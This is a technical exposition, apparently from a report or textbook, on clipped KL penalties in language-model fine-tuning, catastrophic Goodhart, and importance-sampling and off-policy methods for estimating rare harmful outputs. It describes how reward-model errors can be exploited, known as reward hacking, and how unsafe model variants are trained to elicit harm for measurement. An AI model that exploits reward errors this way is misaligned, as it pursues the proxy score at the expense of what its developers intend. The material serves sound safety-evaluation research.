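The bound on the sampling error comes from a standard inequality for averages of bounded numbers. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and the clipped log-ratio lies between −τ and τ, so the reward minus β times the log-ratio has a range of 1 + 2βτ. A smaller τ narrows this range and tightens the bound. The first part of α is due to the choice of prompts, so extra responses to the same prompts can't reduce it.

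The clipping error does not depend on n or K, so collecting more data does not change it. It is an upper bound on how much the clipped objective exceeds the unclipped one. Tang and colleagues also give the exact difference, which is β times the average of (ℓ minus its clipped value). In the two-outcome example with τ = 2 and β = 0.05, the bound and the exact difference both equal 0.00013.

This bound applies to a policy fixed in advance. If a developer uses the same batch to choose among checkpoints saved beforehand, the sampling error grows with the logarithm of the number of checkpoints. Choosing among 20 checkpoints raises the error by about 36% at 95% confidence.

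### A rule for choosing the limit

A higher limit increases the sampling error and reduces the clipping error. Raising τ slightly adds 2βα to the first per unit of τ and takes β times the share of responses with |ℓ| above τ from the second. The bound is therefore lowest when

share of responses with |ℓ| above τ = 2α.

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the rule gives the following shares.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Share of responses to clip |
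|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | all (τ = 0) |
| 64 | 16 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 12.7% |
| 8,000 | 1 | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | 8 | 4.0% |
| 16 million | 8 | 0.1% |

In the first row, the rule removes the penalty. The second row uses the batch size from the GRPO runs by Liu, Li and colleagues described earlier. The third and fourth rows have the same number of responses, but spreading them over more prompts nearly halves the share to clip. Tang and colleagues show that one response per prompt minimises the sampling bound if every response takes the same amount of compute. If processing a prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, four responses per prompt is best.

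The rule minimises an upper bound, and the bound can be far above the real error because it depends on the range of the log-ratios instead of their actual spread. If 1,000 prompts with eight responses each all behave like the two-outcome example, and β is 0.05, the unclipped penalty has a standard error of about 0.00008. The bound for the same noise is about 0.03.

Here 99.9% of responses have |ℓ| = 0.00099, so clipping up to 12.7% of them requires a very low limit, τ = 0.00099. The average log-ratio then falls from 0.0036 to −0.00099, which turns the penalty into a small reward for drifting. After multiplying by β, the bias is 0.00023, nearly three times the standard error that clipping was supposed to reduce.

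This result occurs because the rule clips the responses that have moved furthest from the reference model, and a rare new harm is likely to be among them. A harmful reply with a probability of 0.001 and the largest log-ratio is clipped unless there are about 16 million prompts.

Tang and colleagues suggest estimating the limit from the log-ratios in the batch. They acknowledge that this makes the rule a heuristic, because their theorems assume a limit fixed beforehand. They report no training experiment, so there is no evidence that the rule produces better models than a hand-picked limit. The rule also omits β, which cancels in the derivation, although β determines how much a given limit weakens the penalty relative to the reward.

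### What a clipped penalty permits

Suppose a model moves all its probability to a response with probability e^(−50) under the reference model. The log-ratio is 50, so the exact penalty is 50β. Clipping the log-ratio at τ < 50 reduces the penalty to τβ. For β = 0.05 and τ = 10, the exact penalty is 2.5 and the clipped penalty is 0.5.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an error in the reward model can outweigh a penalty of 0.5 but not one of 2.5. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores this response 1 and every other response 0. Under the exact penalty, the best policy gives the response a probability of about e^(−30), or one in ten trillion. Under the clipped penalty, every best policy gives it a probability of at least 99.995%.

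The limit matters less if β is large. In the previous section's example with a faulty reward model and β = 0.2, the exact penalty kept the harm rate at 0.15%. A limit of τ = 10 does not change this optimum, because moving all the probability to the harmful reply would add a penalty of 2 and gain only 1 in reward. With τ = 2 the penalty for this move is only 0.4, so the optimal policy always gives the harmful reply. As a rough guide, clipping becomes dangerous when βτ is smaller than the reward a model could gain by exploiting an error.

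Longer responses are also more likely to reach the limit if the program clips the log-ratio of the whole response. An average log-ratio of 0.01 per token adds up to 40 over 4,000 tokens, so a limit of 10 would clip ordinary reasoning. Once every response is above the limit, they all get the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't affect the choice between them. A limit of τ on each token's log-ratio is much looser, since T tokens can contribute up to τ·T in total.

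### Limits in training libraries

Tang and colleagues describe clipping each sample's log-ratio as a common way to stabilise training, and cite the PPO clip and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But the PPO clip acts on a different ratio, and the textbook's sample code for the KL penalty sums the token log-ratios without clipping.

The source code of verl limits k3 token by token, but does not limit k1 or k2. It restricts the log-ratio to between −20 and 20, computes k3, and then restricts the result to between −10 and 10. These limits were already the same in version 0.5.

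Only the upper limit of 10 on the result affects the penalty, because k3 is never negative and passes 10 well before the log-ratio reaches 20 in either direction. It reaches 10 when a token has become about 60,000 times as likely as under the reference model, or about one fourteenth as likely. The limit is therefore very loose when training makes a token more likely and fairly tight when training makes it less likely.

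With k3 in the loss, a token beyond the limit has no gradient. If the rare refusal in the previous section were a single token, verl's limit would change its multiplier from −499 to zero. The limit prevents the large multipliers that DeepSeek's engineers blamed for unstable training, but it also removes k3's protection against forgetting on the tokens the model has forgotten most.

An option called "k3+" avoids this by reporting the clipped k3 value but taking the gradient from unclipped k2. The reported penalty for a token can then stay at 10 while the gradient continues to grow with the log-ratio.

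TRL, another widely used library, also estimates the divergence with k3 in its GRPO trainer, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. But β is zero by default, so there is no penalty to clip unless the user turns it on. A recipe in the Hugging Face documentation for training in the style of DeepSeek's R1-Zero uses β = 0.001. At that strength, even the exact penalty for always giving the e^(−50) response is only 0.05, so removing the clip would protect the model very little.

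### How much the exact penalty protects

Even with an exact, unclipped penalty, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can multiply the odds of a response by up to e^(1/β), which is about 485 million for β = 0.05. A faulty reward could then raise the harm rate in the two-outcome example from 0.001% to 99.98%. The exact penalty keeps the e^(−50) response rare only because its initial probability was so low.

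The problem is worse for rewards without an upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write such a learned reward as the true value of a response plus an error, and study whether the KL penalty can protect against the error. Whether it can depends on whether the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

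They prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves any average reward one likes with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction raises the probability of rewards above t to c/t and scales down everything else. The average reward then rises by about c or more, because the model gets more than t on a share c/t of its responses. The divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P(reward above t)).

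With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases, which doesn't happen with a light tail. The next table shows this for c = 10, using one tail of each kind. Its last column shows the light-tailed case when the program clips the log-ratio at 10.

| Threshold t | KL, heavy tail (t^−3) | KL, light tail (e^−t) | Clipped penalty, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
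| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10 | 0.00009 |

When the tail is light, the exact penalty is about 10β for a gain of about 10, however high the threshold. The strategy therefore improves the objective only if β is below about 1. Clipping removes the protection that a larger β gives, because it limits the penalty to τβ for each extreme response, however improbable the response was. The total penalty then goes to zero as the threshold rises, for any reward without an upper limit. So even if a strong enough exact penalty would contain a light-tailed error, the error can be as easy to exploit with the clipped penalty as a heavy-tailed one.

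The heavy-tailed result applies to language models because the only randomness in generating text comes from the model's own choices, and the reward depends only on the finished response. If the true value is light-tailed but the error makes the learned reward heavy-tailed, the learned reward can grow without limit while the true value ends up no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the true value and the error are instead independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

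The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which could still improve the true value. They think failure is more likely when a developer holds the divergence at a fixed target, which some systems do by adjusting β. A model that occasionally exploits errors in the reward can then raise its reward by making each exploit more extreme and using less of its allowed divergence on ordinary quality.

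### Are real reward errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens from a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, its scores were ambiguous, while the smaller model's looked normal. These results favour light tails, because a chat model is the more realistic reference.

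Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also used an optimiser to search for high-reward token sequences. The best sequence it found for the larger model had a log-probability of −1,339.7 under the chat model. Giving this sequence 1% of the probability would add 13.35 to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is a poor exploit because picking high-reward responses from the chat model's own output would raise the average reward far more at the same divergence.

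The sequence also shows how a whole-response limit differs from a token-level one. Clipping the log-ratio of the whole response at 10 would reduce the sequence's contribution to the KL divergence from 13.35 to about 0.09. At β = 0.05, the penalty would fall from 0.67, which is far more than the gain in reward, to 0.005, which is less than the gain. Clipping each token's log-ratio at 10 would change the penalty much less, because the log-probability averages about −10 per token.

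The tests are reassuring about these two reward models, but they covered few models, and the search examined only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Light-tailed errors also don't ensure that selecting for higher scores improves the true value, unless the errors are independent of that value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value follows a normal distribution and the reward model makes large errors only on responses of average true value. Selecting for ever higher scores then favours these responses, so the true value does not improve.

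They think this kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising a learned reward eventually lowered the true one, even though open reward models seem to be light-tailed. They add that OpenAI's reward models, which those experiments used, may have had heavier tails. Either way, they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so far.

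KL divergence has better support as a measure of forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) in which the divergence between the original and trained models on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the model forgot of its old tasks. They measured KL(π_0‖π), where π_0 is the original model. This is the direction that k3 in the loss penalises, and it is a poor measure of a new harm that the original model almost never produced.

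### Penalising the χ² divergence instead

One alternative is to penalise the χ² divergence, which averages the probability ratio rather than its logarithm. This penalty limits the reward-shift error in Tang and colleagues' bound, for which KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee. A reward model's average error on the current model's responses is at most √(1 + χ²) times its root-mean-square error on its training data.

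The difference is clearest for the heavy-tailed reward in the table. As the threshold rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003, but the χ² divergence rises from about 100,000 to 100 million. By the same inequality, a policy cannot gain unlimited reward at a small χ² divergence if the reward has finite variance under the reference model. If the tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite, a χ² penalty can also fail.

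A χ² penalty also limits bounded rewards more tightly. Its best policy multiplies the probability of each response by

1 + (R − average reward under the reference model)/(2β),

as long as this is not negative for any response. For rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than 1 + 1/(2β) times as likely, compared with the factor of e^(1/β) in the odds that a KL penalty allows. With the faulty reward model and β = 0.05, the harm rate would rise from 0.001% to 0.011%, instead of 99.98%.

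The same restriction applies to good responses. If the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a χ² penalty with β = 0.05 lets the success rate rise only to 1.1%, while a KL penalty of the same strength lets it rise to nearly 100%. Lowering β allows more learning but also more exploitation of errors.

The penalty is also hard to estimate. With fresh samples, 1 + χ² is the average of π/π_ref, so it depends heavily on the responses with the largest ratios. In the two-outcome example, nearly all of the divergence comes from a reply that appears once in 1,000 samples. For long responses, slight differences at each token make the ratios unusable, as with whole-response importance weights. Clipping the log-ratio at τ would reduce the noise but also limit each ratio to e^τ. At τ = 2, the penalty for moving all the probability to any one response, however rare, would be at most 6.4β.

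## Estimating rare harmful outputs with another model's samples

Estimation was hard in the two-outcome example because the sampling model produced harmful outputs less often than the current model. An evaluator who isn't limited to logged conversations can instead sample from a model that produces them more often than the current model does.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for how well this works. Let θ be the current model's harm rate, r the sampling model's harm rate and n the number of samples. The variance of the plain weighted estimate, divided by θ², is

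(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the current model's *harmful* replies from the sampling model's harmful replies. The term (1 − r)/r is large if the sampling model seldom does harm. The term χ²/r is large if it does harm in different ways from the current model, or in very different proportions.

If the sampling model gives harmful replies half the time and all of them have the same weight, 100 samples give a standard error of 10% of θ, however small θ is. Direct sampling needs about 100/θ samples to reach the same relative error.

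### 1,000 weighted samples against 10,000 direct ones

Angell and colleagues tested this on five small open models with safety training, using the unsafe versions described earlier and 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. For each request, they drew 1,000 replies from the unsafe version, computed the weighted harm rate, and compared it with the unweighted harm rate in 10,000 replies from the original model. Another language model judged which replies were harmful.

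The weighted estimates generally agreed with the direct ones and, according to Angell and colleagues, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They ran a similar test on two of the models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), with 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. Weighted sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

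These results are good evidence for harm rates of about 0.001 and above. At a rate of 0.001, 10,000 direct samples contain about ten harmful replies, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. At a rate of 0.0001, the same number of samples contains one harmful reply on average. The standard error of the direct estimate is then as large as the rate, so agreement with it is weak evidence that another estimate is accurate.

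### Rates below one in 10,000

The lowest nonzero rate that 10,000 direct samples can give is 0.0001. Angell and colleagues excluded from the comparison every request whose direct samples contained no harmful reply. They report that this removed 0.5% of the requests for Llama-3.2-1B, 26% for Llama-3.1-8B, 36% for Qwen2.5-7B, 73% for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. The comparison therefore covered the fewest requests for the safest models, for which direct sampling is least useful.

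Leaving out the zeros also distorts the comparison near the limit. A request with a true harm rate of 0.00001 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply in 10,000 samples. The comparison includes the request only if it does, and the direct estimate is then at least 0.0001. That is at least ten times too high, so a correct weighted estimate looks too low by the same factor.

Angell and colleagues nevertheless report much lower rates. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimate Phi-4's harm rate at 5 × 10⁻¹². Nobody has checked this estimate. If it is correct, a direct check would require about 200 billion samples to produce one harmful reply on average.

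The judge's mistakes are another reason to doubt the estimate. The method estimates how often the judge would *call* a reply harmful, so the true value includes those mistakes. A rate of 5 × 10⁻¹² is possible only if the judge wrongly flags fewer than one in 200 billion of Phi-4's replies to this question. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. The estimate leaves out any harmless replies that the judge would flag if Phi-4 writes them but the unsafe version almost never does.

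The same doubt applies to their finding that small changes in wording can shift harm rates by several orders of magnitude. They had another model reword each request in 25 ways. For the question above, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated rate by a factor of 300 million, to 0.0015. Direct samples confirm that rewording matters. With 100 replies per request, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply rose from 5% for the original wording to 31% for the worst rewording with Phi-4, and from 11% to 61% with Llama-3.1-8B. But these samples check the high rates, and the factor of 300 million depends just as much on the estimate of the low rate.

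### A missed form of harm

A very low estimate can mean either that harm is very rare or that the sampling model doesn't produce the current model's main kind of harmful reply. Suppose harmful replies take two forms, an answer with warnings (form A) and a blunt answer (form B), which an unsafe version of the model would be more likely to give.

| | Form A | Form B | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the current model | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.999 |
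| Probability under the sampling model | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.499999 |
| Importance weight | 900 | 0.0002 | 2.0 |

A batch of 1,000 samples contains form B about 500 times, but only one batch in 1,000 contains form A. The estimate is therefore almost always close to 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001, with a standard error of 3%. The true rate is 0.001, ten times as high.

Nothing in such a batch reveals the error. The harmful replies all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 100%. Counting them exposed the problem in the two-outcome example, but here the count is 500, which looks large enough. The mean weight is only 0.0009 below 1, well within its standard error of about 0.03. Yang and colleagues warn that harmful replies that never appear in the sample can make the true divergence arbitrarily large while the effective sample size stays high.

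The χ² divergence between the two models' harmful replies is about 405,000. By their formula, the evaluator would need about 800 times as many samples from this sampling model as with direct sampling to get the same precision.

When form A does appear, its weight of 900 raises the estimate to about 0.9. Capping the weight at 10 would bring that batch's estimate down to a more plausible 0.01 or so. But by the capping formula, it would also lower the expected estimate from 0.001 to 0.00011, whatever the sample size. With ten million samples, form A would appear about ten times. The uncapped estimate would then have a relative standard error of about 30%, while the capped estimate would be close to 0.00011 and look precise.

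Comparing the estimate with direct samples would reveal the problem at these rates, because 10,000 replies from the current model would include about nine of form A. If both of the current model's harm rates were 1,000 times lower, there would be a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 replies was harmful. The request would then be one of those that Angell and colleagues left out.

### Mixing in the current model

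One safeguard is to draw part of the sample from the current model itself. Let ν be the unsafe version, and suppose that before each response the program picks the current model with probability α and the unsafe version otherwise. The sampling distribution is then

μ(y) = α·π(y) + (1 − α)·ν(y).

The mixture's probability of producing a response, μ(y), is at least α·π(y), so the weight π(y)/μ(y) can't exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, no response has a weight above 10. Unlike a cap, this limit causes no bias, because the mixture produces the response often enough to justify the lower weight. The weight must be computed with the mixture's probability for every response, whichever of the two models generated it.

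The limit also bounds the standard error. The average of w²·f under μ equals the average of w·f under π, which is at most θ/α when θ is a harm rate. For a rare harm, the standard error is therefore at most about √(1/α) times that of direct sampling with the same number of responses, or 3.2 times for α = 0.1. In the example above, the weight of form A falls from 900 to 9.9.

But a batch from the mixture is no more likely to contain form A than the direct samples in it are. With α = 0.1, a batch of 1,000 contains about 100 responses from the current model, and 91% of batches still miss form A. The mixture makes the occasional overestimates much smaller, but the usual estimate is still 0.0001.

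*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses whole-response mixtures of this kind. In their main runs, about 3% of the responses came directly from the model under study, which limits the weights to about 35.

Angell and colleagues mix the models differently. They average the two models' next-token probabilities at every token:

μ(next token) = α·π(next token) + (1 − α)·ν(next token).

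Each token's weight is again at most 1/α, but the weights multiply, so the limit for T tokens is α^−T, or about 10³⁰ with α = 0.5 and 100 tokens. Angell and colleagues point out that any α above zero keeps the KL divergence of the current model from the sampling model finite. With these values, however, the upper bound on the divergence is 69, and at that bound the Chatterjee–Diaconis count is also about 10³⁰ samples.

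Few responses have weights near this limit, since the unsafe version would have to give every token a probability of almost zero. If it gives a low probability to only three tokens, those tokens contribute a factor of at most α^−3, or 8 for α = 0.5. Angell and colleagues can also switch to the current model partway through a response, after which every token has a weight of 1. If the switch happens after ten tokens, the limit for α = 0.5 is about 1,000, which is far below 10³⁰ but still about 500 times the limit from mixing once per response.

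### Tests with known answers

Checking an estimate of a very rare event's probability requires a second way to find that probability. Yang and colleagues use the appearance of a particular token anywhere in a response as the event. At each position of an ordinary response, the model assigns a probability to that token coming next. They sum these probabilities from the start of the response through the token's first appearance, or over the whole response if it never appears. The average of these sums converges to the event's exact probability as the number of responses grows. Every response contributes to the average, even if the token never appears. With about a million responses, the standard errors were around 1% for events as rare as one in a billion.

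Yang and colleagues trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event often, with a penalty for departing from the original. They tested this on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model. For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, they drew 128 samples per estimate after training. On average, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 15 of the truth. For 50-token responses and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, getting 95% of estimates within a factor of ten took about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million when sampling directly from the original model. Including training, the method used about 950 times less computation than direct sampling.

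Importance sampling can measure extremely rare outputs, at least for small models, short responses and simple events. The gains shrank when the event could happen in more ways. For events that required three particular tokens in any order, it used at most 196 times fewer samples and 11 times less computation. For the more common of these events, training took more computation than it saved.

The method also depends on the training signal used as a proxy for the event. Yang and colleagues accept that this signal may favour some responses outside the event, since that only wastes samples. But if the signal doesn't cover part of the event, their penalty can't correct the omission. The right signal is obvious when the event is the appearance of a token, but not when it is harm in general, and they did not test harmful behaviour.

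Mean squared error, which favours estimates close to zero, hid failures here too. In one of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, relative mean squared error improved most for the event with the worst estimates. They instead measure error in orders of magnitude and count an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

### Rare prompts

All the estimates so far are of how often the model's random choices lead to harm on a fixed prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead draw the prompt at random and have the model always pick its most likely next token. They estimate how often a random prompt makes the model pick a particular token, so their importance weights are ratios of prompt probabilities.

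The experiments covered three transformers with one, two and four layers, eight prompt distributions, and tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. The reference probabilities came from about 4.3 billion random prompts. That is enough for most of these tokens, but a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times.

Importance sampling did best overall, but it depends on finding prompts that trigger the output. If the search fails, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. No feasible search would find a prompt that produces a chosen output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

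Activation extrapolation is an alternative that doesn't need a prompt that triggers the rare token. Its more successful version splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different prompts as though they were independent. This produces n² artificial activations from n prompts, and some of them may produce the rare token.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling and extrapolation tend to err in opposite directions. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation mostly gave estimates that were too high, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. When they penalised underestimates heavily, extrapolation could beat their own less biased method, so an evaluator who worries most about underestimating risk may prefer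 extrapolation.

They also criticise how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. The scoring formula is undefined for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a real evaluator would not have. The published ranking is therefore based on the adjusted estimates, and the raw ones could be much further from the true probabilities.

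### The worst prompt in a deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how harmful the worst prompt will be when a model receives far more prompts than its developer tested. For each test prompt, they find the probability p of a harmful reply and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Because extreme-value theory suggests that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

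Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by a constant, where p is the harm rate of the worst prompt. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has a harm rate of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a rate of one in 10,000. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so the constant is two thirds. Two more tenfold increases bring −log p to 4.1, so the forecast harm rate for the worst of 100,000 prompts is about 1.7%.

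Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence in place of the harm rate, because computing it requires no sampling. This measure, too, misses harmful replies that give the same information in other words. A smaller test with sampled replies also gave accurate forecasts. No test extrapolated more than three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, and all assumed that users will send the same kinds of prompts the developer tested.

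Angell and colleagues suggest using their weighted estimates as the harm rates in such forecasts. If the estimates missed a form of harm, the forecasts would be less accurate too, because the worst prompts might not be among the ten highest scores. They tested a related forecast on 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst harm rates among the rest, and it performed well. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the forecast carries over to new wordings, but provides little evidence about new kinds of request.

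### Markov chains

Like Angell and colleagues, Dorman and colleagues fix the prompt and study the model's replies, but they need no second model. They start with one reply, cut it at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours extreme values of some score. Repeating this produces a Markov chain, a sequence in which each reply depends only on the one before. They run chains that favour extreme values to different degrees and use reweighting to combine the results with direct samples. The basic version needs only the model's replies, so outsiders could use it through an ordinary programming interface.

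Dorman and colleagues applied the method to an eight-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. The chains let them estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude below those they could detect with 4.2 million direct samples. Doubling the chains' length still changed some of the lowest estimates considerably, and they consider those reliable only to the nearest order of magnitude.

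The method needs a score that rises gradually towards the rare behaviour, as a readability score does. A verdict of harmful or harmless gives every harmless reply the same score, so it can't guide a chain towards harmful ones. Dorman and colleagues propose using a smoother quantity that correlates with the behaviour, such as a reward model's output.

Yang and colleagues tried this with their token events on GPT-2 Small, using the token's average log-probability as the score.

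| True probability | Markov chains | Yang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

For the three rarest events, the chains never produced the token. Yang and colleagues note that chains can fail this way and still pass the standard convergence check. That check compares several chains with one another, so it does not detect replies that all of them miss.

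The comparison somewhat disadvantages the Markov chains. Yang and colleagues gave the chains slightly more computing time than their own method, but ran each for only 1,219 steps per setting, compared with 40,000 in the original study, and did not tune the settings to each event. Longer chains might have found some of the missing tokens.

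## Judging a new model from an old model's logs

A developer replacing a model often has a large log of the old model's conversations, some of them already graded for harm. These conversations are off-policy samples, and importance weights can in principle turn them into an estimate of the new model's harm rate. An evaluator who works from logs is limited to what the old model wrote, and can't sample from a model built to produce harmful responses more often.

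The estimate is the sum of the weights of the harmful replies divided by the total number of replies. In a conversation with several turns, the weight is the product of the ratios for every token the model wrote. The users' messages need no ratios if users respond the same way to the same conversation so far, whichever model is writing, because their probabilities then cancel.

### What the log must contain

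The evaluator can compute the new model's probabilities at any time, but the old model's should come from the log. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, point out that weighting needs only the probabilities of the actions the old policy took, so logging one number per token is enough. They warn that estimating the probabilities afterwards can bias the result, and that their method doesn't apply where guarantees are essential and the probabilities weren't logged.

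The log must record the probability with which the sampler chose each token, after temperature and truncation are applied. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1 at a temperature of 1, and the only alternative has 0.9. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler picks the unlikely token only 1.2% of the time. If the log records 0.1, the token's weight is about an eighth of what it should be, and so is the estimated rate of harmful responses that begin with that token.

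The log also needs:

- the tokens themselves, because the same text can split into tokens in more than one way;
- any hidden reasoning, because the probability of the visible reply alone is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it;
- everything the model read, including the system prompt and the output of tools;
- the model version and the sampling settings, including which tokens the sampler excluded.

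If the new model has a different token vocabulary, token ratios don't exist, and the evaluator has to compare the probabilities of whole texts.

### A cautious limit on reward is an incautious one on harm

Capping the weights lowers the expected estimate of any quantity that is never negative. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses this to get a lower limit on the reward of a new policy. A company choosing an advertising policy can safely act on such a limit, because if even the low figure beats the current policy, switching is probably worthwhile. But underestimating harm is dangerous, and Chandak and colleagues note that even the upper end of a confidence interval around a capped average may lie below the true value.

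The remedy is the upper limit described earlier, 1 minus the capped rate of *safe* replies. Chandak and colleagues generalise this by subtracting the largest possible value of f (1 for a harm rate) before weighting and adding it back afterwards. The product w·(f − 1) is never positive, so its long tail is negative, and cutting off that tail can only raise the average.

In the two-outcome example, a cap of 10 places the harm rate between 0.0001 and 0.001. An evaluator who published only the capped rate of 0.0001 would understate the harm tenfold.

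### Adding sampling error

These limits are expected values, and a finite log adds noise. Thomas and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true average ≥ mean of capped values − 7c·log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) − √(2V·log(2/δ)/n).

Here c is the cap on w·f, n is the number of samples and V is the sample variance of the capped values. The first deduction grows with the cap, and the second grows with the spread of the weights. A lower cap reduces both deductions but also lowers the mean.

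One test of the bound used a standard control problem in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. Each run was scored from 0 to 1 before weighting. Over 100,000 runs of up to 20 steps, the weighted scores averaged 0.191. The largest was 316, but weighted scores of around 2.5 billion were possible.

| Method | Lower limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues' capped bound | 0.154 |
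| Bound based on the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| The same variance-based bound without a cap | −129,703 |
| Bound based only on the possible range | −5,831,000 |

The theorem requires a cap fixed in advance, so they choose it using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* sets its cap using the same data it analyses, and acknowledges that the theory doesn't strictly allow this.

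An evaluator can get an upper limit on harm by applying the bound to safe replies and subtracting the result from 1. Suppose a log of 10,000 replies from the two-outcome example contains no harmful ones, as happens 90% of the time. Every weight is then 0.999 and V is zero. With a cap of 1, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 0.0019, which is correct and fairly close to the true rate of 0.001. Increasing the cap to 10 raises the limit to 0.0096 and gains nothing, because no safe reply has a weight above 1.

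Bootstrapping, which resamples the log many times to see how much the estimate varies, would do badly on the same data. If the log has no harmful replies, no resample can have any either, so the interval for the weighted harm rate would run from zero to zero. Chandak and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were narrower than intervals with guaranteed coverage, but could miss the true value more often than their stated confidence allows.

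### When the interval is too wide

The limit of 0.0019 depends on all the safe replies having the same weight. With real models these weights vary, and they vary more for longer replies. The next table applies the bound to a new model that *never* does harm, using the earlier assumption of a χ² of 0.01 per token and roughly normal log-weights. It gives the typical upper limit on the harm rate at 95% confidence, with the best cap in each case.

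| Length of reply | 10,000 logged replies | 1,000,000 logged replies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 1.1% | 0.09% |
| 100 tokens | 5% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 tokens | 64% | 19% |

For a harm with a rate of 0.001, only the top right figure would be useful. With replies of 1,000 tokens, even a million safe conversations can't rule out a harm rate of nearly one in five. The interval is too wide to support a release decision if its upper end exceeds the harm rate the developer will accept, and with replies of ordinary length it exceeds that rate almost immediately.

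The published applications involve much shorter sequences of choices. Thomas and colleagues tested their method on a simulator built from a large company's website data, where a policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per user. They needed data from two million logged users to show with 95% confidence that a new policy, whose true click rate was about 12% higher, was better than the old one. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) also argues that bounds from importance sampling can need prohibitive amounts of data, and proposes bootstrapping with a learned model of the environment.

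Choosing a better cap doesn't solve the problem. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) also reports that there are no good practical ways to tune the cap, and bases its method on self-normalised weights instead.

### Replaying conversations without weights

Many evaluations avoid weights by replaying old data. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* explains that this is legitimate only when the evaluator can recompute every step between the change and the measurement. Replay works for an image classifier because the evaluator can run a new classifier on old images and compare its answers with the known labels. It also works for a single reply from a language model if the evaluator can run the new model and grade its reply. It doesn't work when the measurement depends on the user's next message, because no one can recompute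 that message.

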